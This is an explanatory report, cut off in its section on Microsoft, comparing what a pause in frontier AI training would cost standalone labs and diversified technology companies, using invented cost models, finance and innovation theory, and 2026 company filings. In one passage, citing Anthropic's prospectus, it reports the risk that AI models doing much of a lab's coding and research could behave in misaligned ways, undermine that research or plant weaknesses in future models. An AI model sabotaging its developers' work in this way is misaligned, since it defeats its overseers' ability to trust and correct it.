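# Why pausing frontier AI training would cost diversified technology companies and standalone AI labs different amounts

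## What a pause would cost, and how each developer is financed

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Training one occupies many thousands of specialised chips for months, and developers finance this in different ways. Google DeepMind and the AI groups at Meta and Microsoft belong to diversified companies, which earn most of their profit from other businesses such as advertising, software and cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone labs. Almost all their income comes from their own models, and investors supply the rest of the money they need. xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, was also a standalone lab until his rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed it in February 2026.

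Campaigners have asked developers to pause since 2023. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that by July 2026 some of the labs' own employees were asking for a slowdown. Whether a company could agree to one depends partly on what it would lose, which may differ between a lab that depends on its models for income and a company that could survive without them.

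### What counts as a pause

Frontier training is training meant to produce a model more capable than any the developer already has. A pause is a deliberate stop to that training. Customers keep buying and using the existing models, and engineers can still fix faults, study safety and train smaller, cheaper models.

Stopping sales would be much more drastic than pausing training, because revenue would end at once. Under a pause, revenue continues and the harm builds up slowly as the models on sale age. Delaying a release also differs from a pause, because the developer has already paid to train the model and may be training its successor in the meantime. Anthropic did not immediately publish its Mythos model in 2026, but that decision did not require it to stop any training.

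Slowing AI development is also less than a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed "pacing", under which companies keep training but take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it. Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable and again argued for a slowdown. Yet it also announced a delay with a planned end, which is close to a short pause. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for its next model from November to January, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

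### Pausing alone and pausing together

A developer can pause unilaterally, while its rivals keep training, or in coordination with the other leading developers. A unilateral pause costs it more, mostly because customers compare its model with the others on sale at the time. A developer that pauses alone falls further behind each month and is still behind when it restarts. If all the leaders pause, their ranking stays roughly the same, and each loses only the extra business that a stronger model would have brought in.

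A pause does less harm to a developer that is ahead of its rivals. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes "burning a lead", in which a developer uses its head start for safety work without falling behind, from dropping out of the race, in which it accepts that others will pass it. A developer four months ahead can pause for about four months before anyone overtakes it.

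The heads of Anthropic, a standalone lab, and Google DeepMind, part of a diversified company, have each suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators stepping in, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company argued there that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would consider a slowdown credible only if several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms and each could check on the others.

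That argument is convenient for a company that would rather keep training, and not everyone accepts it. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for a three-month pause. It predicts that a public pause would put heavy pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow, that slower rivals could not catch up much in three months, and that some investors would trust Anthropic more for it. A commenter replied that a company can use a unilateral pause only once, with very little chance of setting off a global one. Both are guessing how rivals would react, and the cost of the pause depends on that reaction. If rivals follow within weeks, the unilateral pause becomes a coordinated one, and the company keeps most of the business it would otherwise have lost.

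Developers that agreed to a joint pause would each have a strong profit motive to cheat, since one that trained in secret could take customers from all the others. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the Axios headline, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks the situation may be less bad than that comparison suggests. He imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, where the chance of human extinction is 50% if your side builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have reason to rush if the rival is rushing. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and few gains from winning would be worth that. So both "everyone races" and "everyone waits" can be stable. The numbers are illustrative, and a company that doubts the danger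 will consider only the sales it would lose by pausing.

### Adding up the cost

For a pause of T months, the cost to a developer has five parts:

cost = profit lost on AI products + damage to other businesses + payments for idle capacity + dearer capital − spending saved

As an example, a hypothetical lab sells $2 billion of AI services a month, keeps half of that after the cost of serving customers, and pauses frontier training for six months while its competitors continue.

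The profit lost on AI products builds gradually, as rivals release better models and customers leave at a steady rate. By the end of the sixth month, sales are $400 million a month lower than they would have been without the pause. The lab then restarts training and wins the customers back at the same rate. Over the year it loses $2.4 billion of sales, of which $1.2 billion would have been profit. Half of that loss comes after the pause has ended.

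The lab has no other businesses, so damage to other businesses is zero. Suppose instead that it belonged to an advertising company whose search engine makes $5 billion of profit a month. If some searchers left for a rival with a better assistant, and that profit fell by 1% for six months, the parent would lose $0.3 billion.

The lab's contract requires it to keep paying for most of its training chips during a pause, even though they sit idle. It rents the chips for $250 million a month and can return a fifth of them. It pays $200 million a month for the rest, or $1.2 billion over six months.

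Lenders charge a lab more interest when they become less sure of its future. If the lab borrows $10 billion at a rate two percentage points higher than before, it pays an extra $0.2 billion over the year it needs to catch up. If it sells shares instead, a lower share price means it has to sell a larger part of the company to raise the same amount.

A pause also saves the lab some of the money it would have spent on training. Training would have cost $300 million a month, with $250 million for chips and $50 million for data and outside contractors, or $1.8 billion over six months. The lab still owes $1.2 billion of that in rent, which the idle-capacity line counts as a cost, so the net saving is $0.6 billion.

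| Invented six-month pause, $ billion | Lab, alone | Lab, together with rivals | Same AI business inside an advertising company, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit lost on AI products | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Damage to other businesses | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Payments for idle capacity | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Dearer capital | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Spending saved | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| **Total cost** | **0.8** | **−0.1** | **0.9** |

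In a coordinated pause, the lab loses some new sales but no customers to rivals, and it comes out slightly ahead. Its capital remains expensive because an industry-wide pause could unsettle investors everywhere; Axios put roughly 40% of the stock market's value as tied to hopes for AI. The advertising company pays for AI out of its own profits and does not need the loan. It loses slightly more from pausing alone than the lab does, but that loss can be easier to bear because the company also makes $30 billion from advertising in the same six months.

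Doubling the length of a pause doubles the idle rent and the savings, but it quadruples the lost AI profit, because twice as many customers leave and they take twice as long to come back. For the lab pausing alone, the total cost in billions of dollars is T²/30 − T/15, where T is the length of the pause in months. A two-month pause costs it nothing overall, a six-month pause costs $0.8 billion, and a one-year pause costs $4 billion. Getting through a short delay unharmed is therefore little evidence of how a developer would fare in a long pause.

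The weakest assumption is that the lab catches up as fast as it fell behind. Developers now use their models to build the next ones, so a rival with a better model may also do faster research. According to Quartz, Anthropic said that its model Claude accounted for more than 80% of the code contributed to its codebase, and that its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. If so, the lag could widen while a lab stands still, and some customers would never return. The prospectus, though, is meant to sell shares to investors who want growth.

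### Reading the accounts

Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Accountants spread that spending over the years an asset lasts, so only part of it is deducted from operating income each year. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, so it falls by the full amount when the company pays for the asset.

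A company can be profitable while its bank balance shrinks. Suppose it takes in $100, pays $70 in wages, power and other running costs, and buys $50 of chips that will last five years. Its operating income is $20, because only a fifth of the chips' price, $10, is deducted each year. Its free cash flow is minus $20, because the full $50 is counted when it is spent. SpaceX made an operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 while its capital spending was several times as large, as Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

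A pause would affect free cash flow before operating income. A company that cancels next year's chip order saves the full price immediately, but depreciation on the chips it already owns continues to reduce operating income for years.

Net income, the figure in most headlines, also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of what a company owns and owes, so it can be badly misleading for a young lab. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about three times its revenue, based on figures in Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz attributed the first-half loss to notes Anthropic had issued that convert into shares. As the shares rose in value, the company had to record the notes as a larger debt. Its cash flow over those six months was positive.

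Compute commitments are contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years, some of it owed whether or not the capacity is used. They can be far larger than a lab's current revenue. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's at roughly $800 billion, against revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Some commitments are much harder to leave than others. Anthropic has promised Amazon a decade of spending on its cloud, while either side can leave Anthropic's contract for SpaceX's data centres on 90 days' notice, according to *Meet the Father of Claude*, a profile by the investment firm InterCapital. A six-month pause would outlast that notice period but cover only a small part of the ten-year commitment. A company's runway is how long it can keep paying such bills from the money it holds, without raising more.

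### The six developers in December 2026

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, mainly on Google Search, and also runs a large cloud business. It raises new money for AI from the profits of these businesses and by issuing bonds.

Meta develops its models in-house. Nearly all its revenue comes from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps, and it supplements its own cash by borrowing. Unlike Google and Microsoft, it has no large cloud business.

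Microsoft trains its own models and sells other developers' models through its cloud. Business software and cloud services bring in most of its income and pay for most of its investment.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a private company controlled by a non-profit foundation, and Microsoft is one of its largest shareholders. Its revenue comes from subscriptions and from fees paid by businesses that build on its models, and private investors cover the costs that revenue does not. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the company confidentially filed papers for a stock-market listing in June 2026, but had not set a date and said some plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

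Anthropic earns its income from Claude. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. The company separately raised money by selling shares without ordinary voting rights to seven technology companies, including the chipmaker NVIDIA and two diversified competitors, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026).

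xAI, which makes the Grok models, now draws on SpaceX's money. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and analysts expect it to borrow several times its present debt by the end of the decade. It counts as a diversified company, if only just: its AI segment brought in slightly more than half of revenue in the third quarter, but Starlink, its satellite-internet service, accounted for most of the operating income. Part of that AI revenue, as Gerut noted, is rent from Anthropic and Google for the use of SpaceX's computers, which would keep coming in if xAI alone stopped training.

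## The view that standalone labs have the most to lose

On this view, a pause would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google or Meta because a standalone lab has only its models to sell. Customers buy them because they are about as good as any on the market. The lab signs contracts for computing power, and investors buy its shares, on the assumption that sales will keep growing fast. If it stops frontier training while rivals carry on, its models fall behind, its sales grow more slowly, and investors offer less money just when the lab needs more. Google would lose AI sales too, but its search advertising would still pay for its chips.

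Most people who have made parts of this case were writing about Anthropic's shares, not about a pause. Applying their worries to a pause takes extra steps, some much better supported than others.

### One source of income

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and software developers. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. These customers connect their own software to Claude and pay for each token (a short chunk of text) that the model reads or writes. Kedrosky worries that token prices are falling quickly.

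The same customers have driven Anthropic's growth. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the prospectus, reports more than 11,900 customers worth over $100,000 each. It puts net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, a rate of growth no consumer subscription matches. But customers who can increase their spending this much without signing a new contract can also reduce it without cancelling, by sending next month's work to a different model.

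OpenAI depends more on consumers. It doesn't publish its accounts, so outsiders know its sources of revenue mostly from executives' remarks. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, told Bloomberg in October 2024 that consumer subscriptions made up about 75% of revenue. That figure is old, and business sales have grown since. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

Someone who pays a monthly fee for help with letters and homework has little reason to compare models every few weeks. OpenAI's advertising income depends on how many people use ChatGPT and for how long, and those users may stay with a slightly weaker assistant out of habit. So a lag of a few months would probably cost OpenAI less at first than it would cost Anthropic. But advertising puts OpenAI in direct competition with Google and Meta, which can afford to give a good assistant away.

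Anthropic's recent growth offers some evidence of how sensitive its sales are to the quality of its models. Its revenue grew by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 but by only 47% between the second and third. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a period of weaker models, when users disliked several releases of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that demand dips in the summer, and a single quarter isn't enough to separate the two causes. Even in that quarter, sales rose by more than $5 billion.

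Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead earlier in the year largely to its early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead could be short-lived because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out. Customers may also react before any model falls behind. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged only to slow down, but Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that this had already made some startup customers nervous.

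### Spending and share prices that assume growth

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and compute commitments of $895.4 billion. Ten years of sales at that rate would bring in $680 billion, less than the compute commitments alone. According to Huxiu, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic spread its commitments over ten years and kept to that share, it would need average sales of about $187 billion a year, nearly three times the third-quarter rate.

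Anthropic would reach $187 billion a year within nine months if it kept growing at its third-quarter pace, and within three years if it grew by only 10% a quarter, so the plan is less reckless than it sounds. A six-month interruption would not wreck it, but permanently losing the growth would.

Anthropic has little profit to absorb a shock. Its operating profit in the second quarter was $974 million, about 8% of sales, so an 8% drop in revenue with no change in costs would have eliminated that profit. In the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of short-term computing and made an operating loss of $567 million.

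Investors have also paid for growth. In June, Axios listed Anthropic among three American companies that might go public in 2026 at more than $1 trillion each, and $1 trillion is about 15 times Anthropic's annual sales at the third-quarter rate. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, thinks a price like that cannot be right for one strong company among several. He argues in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (2026) that the offering makes sense only if you believe Anthropic is about to win "a race to create a godlike super intelligence". He means this as mockery, but if he is right about what shareholders have paid for, they would take a unilateral pause very badly, because the company would be choosing to stop competing in that race.

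How far the shares would fall depends on what investors think the pause has changed. If they expect the lab to recover its position and earn the same profits six months late, an investor who wants a return of 12% a year would pay about 5.5% less, which takes $55 billion off a $1 trillion company. If they expect the lab to end up as one of five similar suppliers with thin margins, the shares could easily lose half their value, or $500 billion. The argument that standalone labs have the most to lose depends on something like the larger fall, which would happen only if investors believed that a lab could never regain a lost lead.

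The lower share price hurts the lab when it next sells shares, since raising $50 billion would then mean selling 10% of the company rather than 5%. If it raises less, it buys fewer chips, and its next model may be weaker, causing it to lose more customers. Staff departures could make this worse. Alphabet and Meta can avoid this because they can buy the chips with advertising profits.

### The long purse

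Economists have an older version of this argument about price wars, which Lester Telser described in 1966 as the advantage of the "long purse". Suppose two firms are each losing $1 billion a month by selling below cost, and one has $6 billion while the other has $60 billion. The poorer firm has to give up after six months, even if it is just as efficient, and the richer one can then raise its prices.

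Investors might refuse to lend a poorer firm enough to outlast a price war, even if it has a good business. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) explains why. Investors need to be able to threaten to cut off a firm's funding, because otherwise its managers have little reason to perform well or repay them. A rival can exploit that threat by making the firm perform badly. If investors were instead willing to fund the poorer firm through the price war, the richer firm would expect this and would not start one.

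Their model has two periods, illustrated here with invented numbers. A lab needs $10 billion from investors at the start of each year. It earns $8 billion in a bad year and $32 billion in a good one. The two are equally likely, so it earns $20 billion on average. The investors cannot verify which kind of year it was, so after a good year the managers could report a bad one, hand over $8 billion and spend the rest on pet projects.

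If the funding lasted only one year, the managers would always do this. The investors would get back $8 billion for every $10 billion, so they would not invest. With two years, the investors can offer to fund the second year if the managers report a good first year and pay them $19 billion, and to provide no more money if the managers report a bad one.

Managers now do better by telling the truth. If they do so after a good first year, they keep $13 billion and get a second year. With no third year to lose, they will hand over only $8 billion at the end of the second, so that year is worth another $12 billion to them on average, for a total of $25 billion. If they lie, they keep $24 billion and the lab closes. The investors lose $2 billion on the second year, but promising it gets them the $19 billion.

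If the lab in this example also faces a rival with its own cash, the rival can spend $3 billion on price cuts to raise the chance that the lab has a bad first year from 50% to 90%. If the lab closes, the rival earns an extra $10 billion in the second year. The attack makes closure 40 percentage points more likely, so it is worth $4 billion on average, which is more than it costs, and the rival attacks. Investors who expect this will not fund the lab in the first place.

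Suppose the investors try to protect the lab by promising a 25% chance of funding even after a bad year. The attack then makes closure only 30 percentage points more likely, so the rival gains $3 billion on average, no more than it spends on the attack. But lying also becomes less risky for the managers, so to keep them honest the investors have to ask for $16 billion after a good year instead of $19 billion.

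| Invented example | Chance of a bad first year | Chance of funding after a bad year | Payment after a good year | Investors' average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict deal, no attack | 50% | 0% | $19 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Strict deal, rival attacks | 90% | 0% | $19 billion | −$1.1 billion |
| Softer deal, no reason to attack | 50% | 25% | $16 billion | $0.75 billion |

Everyone in the example knows that the lab is a good business, since it earns $20 billion on average from $10 billion of spending, but it can still lose its funding. In an earlier version of the paper, *Agency Problems, Financial Contracting, and Predation*, Bolton and Scharfstein stressed that this sets their theory apart from others, in which a predator has to convince its victim that the market is not worth staying in. In their theory, the predator does its damage through the firm's relationship with its creditors.

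A lab that pauses alone causes its own bad year, so the rival does not have to spend the $3 billion. For an AI group inside Alphabet, Alphabet's own managers make the decision about the second year, and they can see what the group has been doing without having to rely on its reports.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus is the best source on how a standalone lab describes this danger to potential investors. In Mowshowitz's reading, the plan Anthropic says it needs to avoid losing to rivals is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help.

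Anthropic says its models already "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It warns that misaligned behaviour by those models could undermine its research or introduce weaknesses into future models, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are.

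The work that Anthropic presents as its route to survival is also a large part of the reason for wanting a pause. Fortune (2026) reported that in June, when Anthropic set out its conditions for joining one, it warned that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". If Anthropic is right that this work decides who wins, it would lose far more than six months of sales by pausing alone.

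The prospectus is consistent with what Anthropic had said before about slowing down. Mowshowitz concludes that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company. A month later, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation. They include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A law would bind competitors too, so Amodei can ask for one without contradicting the business plan.

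The warnings need some discounting, as the growth plan does. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because shareholders can sue over the ones they leave out. Still, Anthropic has told its shareholders in writing that falling behind could be fatal, and it would have to explain to them why it later chose to fall behind, if it did.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would give it some legal room to pause. It must weigh its shareholders' interests against others, including those of anyone its conduct materially affects, as it told investors on the cover of the filing. An ordinary company that gave up profit for the public's safety would have less legal protection.

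### A lab with money in the bank

Unlike the lab in Bolton and Scharfstein's model, Anthropic does not have to go back to investors every year. By the time of the filing it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, by Mowshowitz's count. Kedrosky notes that in the first half of 2026 it earned $1.1 billion in interest, more than its operating loss of about $0.7 billion, but he adds that the interest will disappear as Anthropic spends the cash.

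In the model, no investor would provide that much money in advance. If investors gave the lab both years' funding at the start, they could no longer threaten to withhold money, so the managers would report two bad years and the investors would lose $4 billion. Anthropic's investors did something close to this anyway, probably because they own shares. They gain if the company becomes more valuable, even if it never returns any cash.

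The argument therefore doesn't hold for Anthropic if a pause lasts about six months. The company would lose sales and still owe rent on idle chips, but it could pay its bills without raising money from investors. The argument does hold for a pause of several years, because Anthropic's computing commitments are several times larger than its cash. Anthropic also has less money to draw on than Google, which planned to raise $80 billion on top of its profits from advertising and cloud computing.

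OpenAI may be more exposed. It has not yet listed its shares, and Parekh (2026) wrote in the newsletter post *AI* that people now expect the listing in 2027. A lab that paused a few months before its listing would show investors its weakest growth just when it asked them for the most money. Without published accounts, it is hard to judge how badly OpenAI needs that money.

### What a stock-market listing changes

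A company that sells new shares in a listing keeps the money, even if shareholders who dislike a pause later sell their shares to someone else. Two days before trading began, Anthropic was offering 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At those prices, the sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before costs.

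Shareholders also have little power to forbid a pause, because the founders hold just over half of the votes. Kedrosky says shareholders supply "capital, not control", and Carly Page made the same point in a Register article quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Investors care about founder control. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 but thought the prospectus could move the score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, partly because nobody outside the company knew how much control the founders would keep.

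Listing also weakens the problem at the centre of Bolton and Scharfstein's model, in which investors cannot see the firm's profits. A listed company publishes its results every quarter and has its yearly accounts audited. If sales slow after an announced pause, shareholders can see roughly by how much and have a good idea why. They could decide to forgive a bad year with a known cause, which investors in the model cannot safely do because managers would always claim to have an excuse. If outside evaluators could confirm that training had really stopped, the excuse would be more believable.

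The remaining pressure comes from the share price. A private lab negotiates its value with a few investors every several months and can explain a pause to them in confidence beforehand. When a lab is listed, people who may know only the headline reset its price every trading day. Employees who own shares see the same price. If the lab needs to sell more shares during a slump, it has to accept what investors will pay.

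Listing has probably made Anthropic less dependent on investors for the next year or two, since it now has more cash, which no one can withdraw. It could become more dependent later if it has to raise tens of billions again after a period of slow growth.

### The weakest step

The best-supported part of the argument is that a standalone lab's income depends on keeping up with its rivals. Anthropic's third quarter is consistent with this, but one quarter is weak evidence, and sales kept growing throughout. The claim that a standalone lab bases its spending on expected growth follows almost directly from the numbers.

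The weakest part of this view is the claim that a pause would cut off a lab's capital at the same time as its income. That would happen only if the lab needed new money before it had caught up and investors believed it never would. Anthropic would not need new money that soon after a six-month pause. In a coordinated pause, investors would have little reason to think a lab could never catch up, because no rival would be pulling ahead. OpenAI might meet both conditions if it paused alone shortly before its listing.

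## The view that large technology companies have as much to lose

Alphabet can use its advertising profits to pay for chips, but competing AI products could reduce those profits. Someone who asks ChatGPT which dishwasher to buy doesn't see the advertisements that Google would have shown beside its search results. Similarly, a firm that uses an AI agent from one of Microsoft's rivals to write reports and fill in spreadsheets may need fewer Office licences. If Google or Microsoft stopped frontier training while OpenAI continued, the company that stopped would lose some AI sales, as a lab would. It might also lose part of its existing business, which is much larger than any lab.

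The hypothetical advertising company that paused alone for six months lost 1% of its search profit, and the pause cost it $0.9 billion in total. If it had lost 10% of that profit, the pause would have cost $3.6 billion, compared with $0.8 billion for the lab. So the argument depends mostly on how many searchers, advertisers and office workers would leave, and how fast.

Leaders of these companies have often said that spending too little on AI is riskier than spending too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of under-investing was dramatically greater for Google than that of over-investing. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate for Meta, but he thought the risk of being too slow was higher. A month later, Satya Nadella argued that Microsoft had to fund its own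 research and models because "in the long run that's what's going to differentiate us", according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*.

All three were justifying very large spending to shareholders. Pichai argued partly that Google could find other uses for any data centres it turned out not to need, which would also be true during a pause. None of them discussed what his company would lose if every leading developer stopped at the same time.

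Amit Mehta, the federal judge who had ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist in search, had less reason to exaggerate. In his September 2025 decision on remedies, he wrote that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. Google wanted him to reach that conclusion because serious competition would justify milder remedies, but he had heard weeks of testimony from both sides. One witness, the Apple executive Eddy Cue, said that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in April 2025, and he blamed AI. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% on the day he testified. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices.

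### Two effects from the economics of innovation

Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) why an incumbent, a company that already dominates its market, may have little incentive to innovate. If it brings out a better product, the new profits largely replace the good profits it already earns, so it gains only the difference. A newcomer gains more from the same product because it has no old profits to replace. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

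Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described an opposite pressure in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). If the newcomer innovates first, the incumbent has to share the market and competition lowers prices, so the two companies together earn less than the incumbent could have earned alone. The incumbent therefore loses more by coming second than the newcomer gains by coming first, which economists call the efficiency effect.

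| Invented example, profit per year | Incumbent | Rival | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody innovates | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The incumbent innovates first | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| The rival innovates first | 40 | 30 | 70 |

If no rival could make the innovation, the incumbent would gain only 10 from it and might not bother. If a rival could, innovating first would be worth 70 to the incumbent, which would earn 110 instead of 40. It would be worth only 30 to the rival, so the incumbent could win an auction for the technology by bidding slightly more than 30. The difference is 40 because competition would reduce the two firms' combined profit by that amount.

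In a coordinated pause, nobody innovates, so the incumbent keeps the profits that an innovation would mostly have replaced. It gives up at most 10 a year, or 5 over six months. If it pauses alone and the rival innovates, it earns 40 a year instead of the 110 it could have earned. Over six months it loses 35, seven times as much as in a coordinated pause, and the loss continues if customers don't come back.

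The incumbent might even be better off with a coordinated pause. If it and the rival are equally likely to innovate first, it can expect 75 a year from racing, less than the 100 it earns now. Racing pays better only if its chance of innovating first is above six in seven. The rival earns nothing until it wins, so the pause costs it 15 a year on average.

Amodei, who runs a lab, has argued for slowing down much more openly than Pichai, Nadella or Zuckerberg, even though on these numbers search companies should be asking for a coordinated pause and labs should be resisting one. Concern about safety may partly explain this. Another reason is that AI brings the large companies new business as well as replacing old business. If innovating raised the incumbent's profit to 200 instead of 110, a coordinated pause could cost it 100 a year, and the replacement effect would hardly matter.

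Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that whoever spends the most is sure to win. Jennifer Reinganum dropped that assumption in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983). When nobody knows how long the research will take, an incumbent that speeds up its work also brings forward the end of its existing profits. She showed that the incumbent will spend less than the newcomer if the new product would make the old one worthless. A superintelligent assistant might make a search engine worthless, so the companies with the most to protect could be the most willing to delay it, provided everyone else delayed too.

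### Where the profits come from

These figures are for the quarter that ended in September 2026.

| Segment | Revenue, $ billion | Share of company revenue | Operating income, $ billion | Share of company operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: Google Services | 96.3 | 75% | at least 31.5 | at least 78% |
| Alphabet: Google Cloud | 30.7 | 24% | 11.1 | 27% |
| Alphabet: Other Bets | 0.4 | under 1% | −2.1 | −5% |
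| Microsoft: Agents and Infra | 76.8 | 83% | 40.6 | 88% |
| Microsoft: Devices and Consumer | 15.5 | 17% | 5.4 | 12% |
| Meta: Family of Apps | 64.2 | 99% | 27.0 | 118% |
| Meta: Reality Labs | 0.4 | 1% | −4.1 | −18% |

The figure for Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, is an estimate. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives operating income for the whole company and for Cloud, and Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026) gives the loss on Other Bets, experimental businesses such as Waymo's self-driving cars. Removing Cloud and Other Bets from the company total leaves $31.5 billion. Services earned more than that, because Alphabet also deducts central costs that it doesn't charge to any segment. These include developing its general AI models, so most of the saving from a pause would appear outside the segments.

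Meta's figures exclude a $9.9 billion charge for settling lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, which Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reported. Adding the charge back to the apps' profit gives a better idea of what they normally earn.

### Alphabet

Search brought in $63.4 billion, half of Alphabet's revenue, and now relies directly on language models. It shows written answers called AI Overviews above the links and offers AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. Pichai credits AI for the growth in searches, which Xinhua reported was the fastest in five years. If he is right and Google's answers became noticeably worse than ChatGPT's, Google would lose some of that growth.

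More searches have not brought faster growth in revenue. Search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter, according to Capital Brief, by 17% in the second, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and by 12% in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing that clicks on its advertisements rose by 8% in the third quarter and 11% over the first nine months. This implies that clicks grew by 12% or 13% in the first half.

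One explanation is that people who have just read a full answer have less reason to click on anything. That would be the replacement effect inside Google's own product, and a better model could make it stronger. General caution among advertisers is a less likely explanation. YouTube's advertising growth also slowed, from 13% to 9%, but Meta's advertising revenue grew by 26% in the same quarter.

Google's partner websites may already be losing readers to written answers. Rijo found that Google showed 14% fewer ads on partner sites and apps than a year earlier, and that its ad business shrank on websites but grew in apps. These partners account for only about 6% of Alphabet's revenue.

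Most of the money in Search comes from people who want to buy something. Google has said in the past that about 80% of searches show no advertisements at the top. Someone looking for a plumber or a cheap flight needs current prices and listings, and a model six months behind the best can present those well enough. Google has more to lose if people start letting an agent make the whole purchase, because they would have good reason to choose the most reliable agent and might never see a page of results.

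YouTube depends mainly on recommendations, which don't need a leading general-purpose model. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year because of demand for AI. But its customers also rent computers and can use other developers' models, so it would lose only part of that business if Gemini models were weaker.

If Alphabet paused, its share price could fall well before its profits did. Its third-quarter results missed investors' expectations, and its shares dropped by more than 10% in after-hours trading, according to 凤凰网科技's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). That took roughly $420 billion off Alphabet's value, close to the $500 billion that a $1 trillion lab would lose if its shares halved. Alphabet's shareholders can therefore lose as much money as a lab's. The company itself would suffer less than a lab, because it depends less on selling new shares.

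### Microsoft

Microsoft's accounts have become less informative on this question. Until the summer of 2026, Microsoft reported Office and its cloud platform, Azure, in separate segments. It now combines them in a segment called Agents and Infra, according to 财联社's *微软十余年来首次大改财报结构* (2026). Nadella said that AI was blurring the boundaries between products. Outsiders can still see Azure's revenue, which was $33.2 billion, or 36% of the total, but not its profit.

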